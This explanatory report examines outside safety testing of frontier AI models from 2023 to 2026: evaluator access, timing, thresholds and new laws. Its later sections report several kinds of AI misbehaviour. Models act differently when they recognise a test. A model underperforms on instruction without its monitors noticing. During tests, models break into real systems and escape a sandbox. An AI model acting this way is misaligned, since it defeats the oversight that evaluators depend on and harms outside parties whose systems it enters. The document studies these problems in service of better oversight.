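Gray later commented on the copy of MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* on the forum LessWrong. He thought Inflection said the right things about red teaming and security but did not address the risks of its own product, a companion that has to understand human psychology. He worried that such a system would be better at changing people's minds and at hiding its behaviour from its operators. Another commenter doubted that it would understand people any better than a model trained on large numbers of books. The government's list recommends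 tests for deception and manipulation, but on the Leverhulme Centre's scale these share 2 points with tests for weapons, cyberattacks, controllability, bias and system security, so leaving them out would hardly affect a company's total.

### Soares's objections

Soares asked what to do when an evaluation signals danger. The company that ran the test can turn to the thresholds it should have set beforehand. It is harder to say what everyone else should do if the leading developers find that they cannot proceed safely while smaller research groups are not far behind. Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety recommends that a company tell the government when a model meets a threshold, and share details of its risk assessments with other developers, but it does not cover what the government or those developers should do next. If they do nothing, a pause gives the world only as much time as the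 smaller groups need to catch up. Soares wanted governments to have a plan for this, which a voluntary list of practices for companies was never likely to include.

He also wrote that companies need to evaluate more than the underlying models. The list's advice on testing whole systems and on testing by deployers mostly covers this.

His complaint about independent risk assessment is harder to answer. The list recommends that, before training a model, a company explain to the government why the training run does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the company writes that justification itself. One outside team might test whether the model helps with biological weapons and another whether it helps with cyberattacks, but no independent body would combine their findings into an estimate of the danger the company poses.

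The actuaries Soares proposed would estimate the risk separately from the value of what the company offers. The list advises companies to consider a model's potential benefits in the risk assessment itself, which makes it easier for a company to talk itself into a release. Actuaries may struggle to do better, though, because they usually price risks from records of past losses, and none exist for an AI catastrophe.

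### What counts as red teaming

A checklist also depends on every company understanding its terms in the same way. RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, held a workshop on red teaming on 12 September 2023 to inform the UK government's thinking before the summit. Hicks, Guest and colleagues (2023) report in *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* that people across the AI field used the term "red teaming" loosely. The participants wanted a common vocabulary and norms on whom to involve, how to run the exercise and how to share the findings.

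Without those norms, a reviewer could give the same mark to a week of attacks by biologists and an afternoon of offensive prompts from contractors. The workshop report stresses that a red team's value depends on who is in it and how well they understand the risk and the likely adversary. The companies' answers seldom gave these details.

The participants thought red teaming was useful for known and medium-term risks, but weaker at finding unknown or chronic risks. They considered it one tool among several and "not a governance mechanism in itself". They wanted any government requirement to be a broad framework for managing risk. These views are a reasonable defence of the Leverhulme Centre's decision to score all nine processes together, but they do not justify using the total to judge one of them. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, which draws on a December 2024 workshop, concludes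 that evaluation methods had still not kept pace with AI.

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, had made its own recommendations in *The UK AI Safety Summit* on 4 October 2023. It called for evaluating a system throughout its life, from risk assessments before training to staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access to a model and the model's own access to other systems. The government's list includes versions of both ideas. Apollo admitted there was limited technical consensus on how to put them into practice, and wanted summit delegates to learn how the limits of current evaluations might constrain safe deployment.

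Apollo sold evaluations and so had an interest in promoting them, which makes its caution about them more credible than its enthusiasm. Its main research topic was whether advanced models could evade standard safety tests. None of the 42 practices specifically covers this, so a company could get full marks for running tests that its model had learned to evade.

### From documents to conduct

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, welcomed the publication exercise after the summit because outsiders could now compare the companies and press them to improve. He was harsher after reading the answers. In *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, he objected to grading them on a curve and one question at a time. He also thought the Leverhulme Centre had underrated OpenAI, which he placed second.

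He complained that OpenAI's policy committed it to nothing, but credited the company with spending more than six months evaluating and fine-tuning GPT-4 before release. He doubted that Meta's extensive red teaming meant much when users could strip out a released model's safeguards within hours.

Close reading can at least show how specific a promise is. The Leverhulme Centre praised Anthropic on capability scaling as the only company to have published a policy. *Responsible Scaling*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared that policy with the same government guidance in more depth. Its top recommendation is that Anthropic and other companies define risk thresholds that others can verify. So even the category in which Anthropic did particularly well had a serious gap concerning what a test result would trigger.

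Companies may not keep even a specific promise. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) stressed a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their safety practices.

One way round this is to test a company's process directly. In 2024, *How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting* did this for the reporting of flaws, another of the nine processes, partly by sending companies test reports. Microsoft and Google DeepMind scored 18 out of 20, Meta 14, Anthropic 13, OpenAI 12 and Amazon 6. A company could have got 17 by listing a contact email and responding to queries. Meta had come last in the Leverhulme Centre's review, 34 percentage points behind Anthropic, but here it finished a point ahead of Anthropic. This shows that a good policy document guarantees little about a particular process, though not that the earlier scores were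 wrong, since the two exercises measured different things.

Model testing is harder for outsiders to check than the handling of flaw reports, because anyone can email a company about a flaw but nobody outside can test an unreleased model without the company's permission. Reviewers therefore need the evaluators or the developer to tell them what happened. The government's list recommends that developers disclose much of this when they release a model, including the time spent on evaluation, the evaluators' independence and their level of access. This recommendation is in the chapter on reporting, where it is one item in a practice worth 2 points.

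## What outside testers were given, 2023 to 2026

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley Park summit, ten governments, the European Union and most of the leading AI developers backed outside testing of the next generation of models. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, the participants agreed that models need rigorous assessment before and after release. Governments also recognised that they had a growing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, but the statement commits none of them to hand over a particular model by a particular date.

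The UK launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the summit to carry out such tests. Its first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due in 2024.

By 2026, outside testers of the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models were getting much of what the government had recommended in 2023. They typically had two or three weeks for testing, and the companies still decided how to interpret the results.

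### A slow start

In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not given AISI access to their models before release. AISI's *Fourth progress report*, published the following month, was more positive and described "real engagement" from the companies. AISI had tested one frontier model before its release. Both accounts can be true, but one test was a small number given that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all released major models since the summit.

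AISI was also still hiring. In June 2023 its parent department employed one AI researcher, and by May 2024 AISI had just over 30 technical staff. Even with full cooperation from the companies, AISI might have struggled to test every major model.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, argued that other testers had little access either. In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (2024), he wrote that many people wrongly believed METR had a standing arrangement to test models early. METR's team had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release in 2023, but he found no sign of special access since then.

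Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro gives one of the fuller accounts of outside access from this period. Testers had "black-box" access for a number of weeks, meaning they could send the model requests and read its replies but could not inspect or retrain it. They could also turn down the safety filters or switch them off, which partly meets the condition on versions without safety mitigations. Filters are separate from the model and block some of its inputs and outputs, so a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may still refuse them when the filters are off.

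Access then improved. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written towards the end of the institute's first year, reported "several" pre-release tests.

### The terms in late 2026

The most useful evidence from 2026 comes from testers who published the terms they worked under. METR (2026) assessed whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could speed up or automate AI research. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested whether an OpenAI model could help with biological weapons and described the work in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The table compares both evaluations with the government's eight conditions.

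| Condition | METR on Claude Mythos 5.1 | SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and expertise | Unpaid; specialists in measuring AI agents | Chose its own methods; virologists on the team |
| Safeguards against leaks | Access through an API | Unclear |
| Sufficient time | 10 business days | 18 days from first access to final report |
| Secure fine-tuning | Unclear | Probably not: the versions differed only in their safeguards |
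| Versions without safety mitigations | Partly: Mythos has looser safeguards than the public version | Yes |
| Model families and internal metrics | Scores on 212 benchmarks; information on other Claude models | Compared with GPT-6 Astra; internal metrics unclear |
| All components of the deployed system | Unclear | Full production safeguards, and versions with some or all of them off |
| Freedom to share results | Published, after Anthropic could review and edit the text | Published its own report 15 days after release |

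This is far more than any company promised in 2023. SecureBio had access especially close to what the department wanted, because it could compare the same model with all, some and none of its biological safeguards. METR could also read the model's reasoning, which is not among the eight conditions. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 rested mainly on information from Anthropic, including questionnaire answers and a staff interview, which METR supplemented with its own tests. An evaluator that works this way learns much more than it could from two weeks of testing alone, but it has to trust the company's figures.

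Both testers were partly independent. METR was unpaid but still needed an invitation to test the next model. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text. SecureBio took suggestions from OpenAI on how to get the best performance out of the model but kept control of its methods. It also reviewed its own work against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments. The department had not explained how anyone would check an evaluator's independence, and a standard like this makes checking easier.

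OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes work with Gray Swan, a company that tests whether hidden instructions in web pages and documents can hijack a model. AISI and Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra's alignment, and AISI also examined how easily people could monitor its reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company ran most evaluations in-house. Outsiders tested versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and their findings informed the decision to launch.

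For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI also ran OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The models had to find their own way into a mock company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses, and both Astra models succeeded. AISI published the results on 1 December, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra came out. The published summary doesn't specify whether the tests took place before release, so it's unclear whether the results could have influenced the launch.

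The evidence on Google is older and weaker. When Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in March 2025, it had no model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release, but named only "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". That August, Google told Time magazine that it had shared the model with AISI only after releasing it. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents, records that outsiders red-teamed the Gemini app but Google did not name them. Google DeepMind now says it involves external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves the company to decide when outside testing is appropriate.

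Giving outsiders access also doesn't guarantee that anyone tests for every major risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the tests that eight companies ran. It credits Anthropic with running its final safety evaluations on the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Although the government's list names chemical weapons, neither Anthropic nor any outsider had evaluated that model for chemical risk.

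### How much time is sufficient?

The department set no minimum, but AISI's own estimates provide a rough yardstick. AISI divided its testing into three tiers:

- **Light:** automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting
- **Standard:** one to two weeks of tests with more manual work, including some expert red teaming
- **Elevated:** several weeks of full expert red teaming, sometimes with trials of how much the model helps people

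AISI planned to move up a tier when a lighter one produced worrying results. It called the scheme a work in progress. Models have since become much more capable and harder to test, so these estimates may now be too low.

By this measure, METR's ten business days were enough for a standard test. SecureBio had longer, but it delivered preliminary findings after four days and received the updated launch candidates only a week before its final report. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra four days after the report. This timetable leaves room to fix a specific fault, but not to run a trial measuring how much the model helps novices.

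A model tested early can change a good deal before release. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release on 9 November. Anthropic had plenty of time to respond, but METR had tested an early snapshot. Testing at several points, as the department advises, would solve this problem if evaluators had the staff to test each model more than once.

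### What the tests changed

SecureBio's work shows that a short outside test can improve a model before release. One of its benchmarks measures whether a model will help someone evade the checks that DNA manufacturers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests and uses separate classifiers to block dangerous exchanges. With the classifiers off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every request on this benchmark, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 per cent.

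SecureBio reported the fault to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had blocked these requests throughout, so they would probably have stopped an ordinary user even before the update. But SecureBio pointed out that an attacker might bypass the classifiers, and that OpenAI might switch them off for trusted customers. This is good evidence for the department's condition on versions without safety mitigations, because a tester with access only to the public version would have missed the fault.

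Outside testers find it harder to change a company's judgement of how much danger is acceptable. Shortly before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, METR published a separate assessment, based on much more internal information, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR estimated a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the relevant threshold in its scaling policy, but Mowshowitz disagreed.

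He accepted Anthropic's decision that the model had not reached its second threshold for biological risk, but complained that nobody knew what score would have reached it. If an informed reader of the test results can't tell what would reach the threshold, the company has not followed the department's advice to set specific thresholds, no matter how good its evaluators' access was.

### What access cannot show

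Outside testers found a serious fault in GPT-6.2 Astra, but nobody knows how many they missed. AISI considered the science too immature for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe. It also wrote that it was far from being able to claim it could draw out everything a skilled and determined user could get from a model. If testers fail to get a dangerous answer, the model may lack the ability, or they may not have found the right approach.

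Models that recognise tests make this worse. Anthropic used tools that read Mythos 5.2's internal activity to look for cases in which the model treated a situation as a test and let that influence what it did. It found them in 43 per cent of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audit, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. As cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Without one, readers can't tell how far to discount a good result.

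OpenAI reported a related problem with GPT-6 Astra. When instructed to do badly on a test, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI saw this mostly when it told the model to evade monitoring, so this is evidence of an ability rather than an inclination. The company also cautioned that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings.

Access is still useful. An evaluator who can see a model's reasoning, for example, is more likely to notice if the model has identified the task as a possible test. But a company could fully meet all eight conditions and still release a dangerous model that had passed every test.

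### When a test reaches the real world

Testing itself did harm in 2026, when Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

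Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported further cases, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, in which their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. OpenAI imposed strict controls on training and evaluations after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

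The department did not foresee this hazard in its advice on evaluation. It recommended hosted access to prevent leaks, which protects the weights but does little to control what the model does. A model on a secure server can still attack a third party's website if the tester has connected it to the internet.

The department recommended testing whether a model could copy itself to other computers, so it knew a model might act outside its intended environment. But it treated this as something to test for, not something that might happen during the test.

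Several of the access conditions increase the danger because they give evaluators a version of the model without safeguards and the tools the public product will have, which may include a web browser. Each outside tester may also build its own test environment, which may have flaws. Anthropic reported that during outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

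Cutting test environments off from the internet is the obvious fix, but it makes tests less realistic. Testers can't see how a model would use a browser if it doesn't have a working one, and an artificial environment may be easier to recognise as a test. A better list would keep the access conditions and add containment conditions: checking the network before the test, monitoring the model's actions during it, and agreeing who can stop the test and who must tell the owner of any system the model damages.

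### From recommendations to law

Some of the 2023 recommendations now have legal force, though the American laws deal more with disclosure than with access. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and how far third-party evaluators took part, though a developer that used none can comply by reporting that. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require published safety frameworks and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the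 Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), although these audits may not involve testing the developers' models. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and test them adversarially. Its code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, comes closest to the department's third practice. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for an evaluator without finding one. Anthropic now engages its outside testers under the framework it uses to comply with both the Californian law and the EU code.
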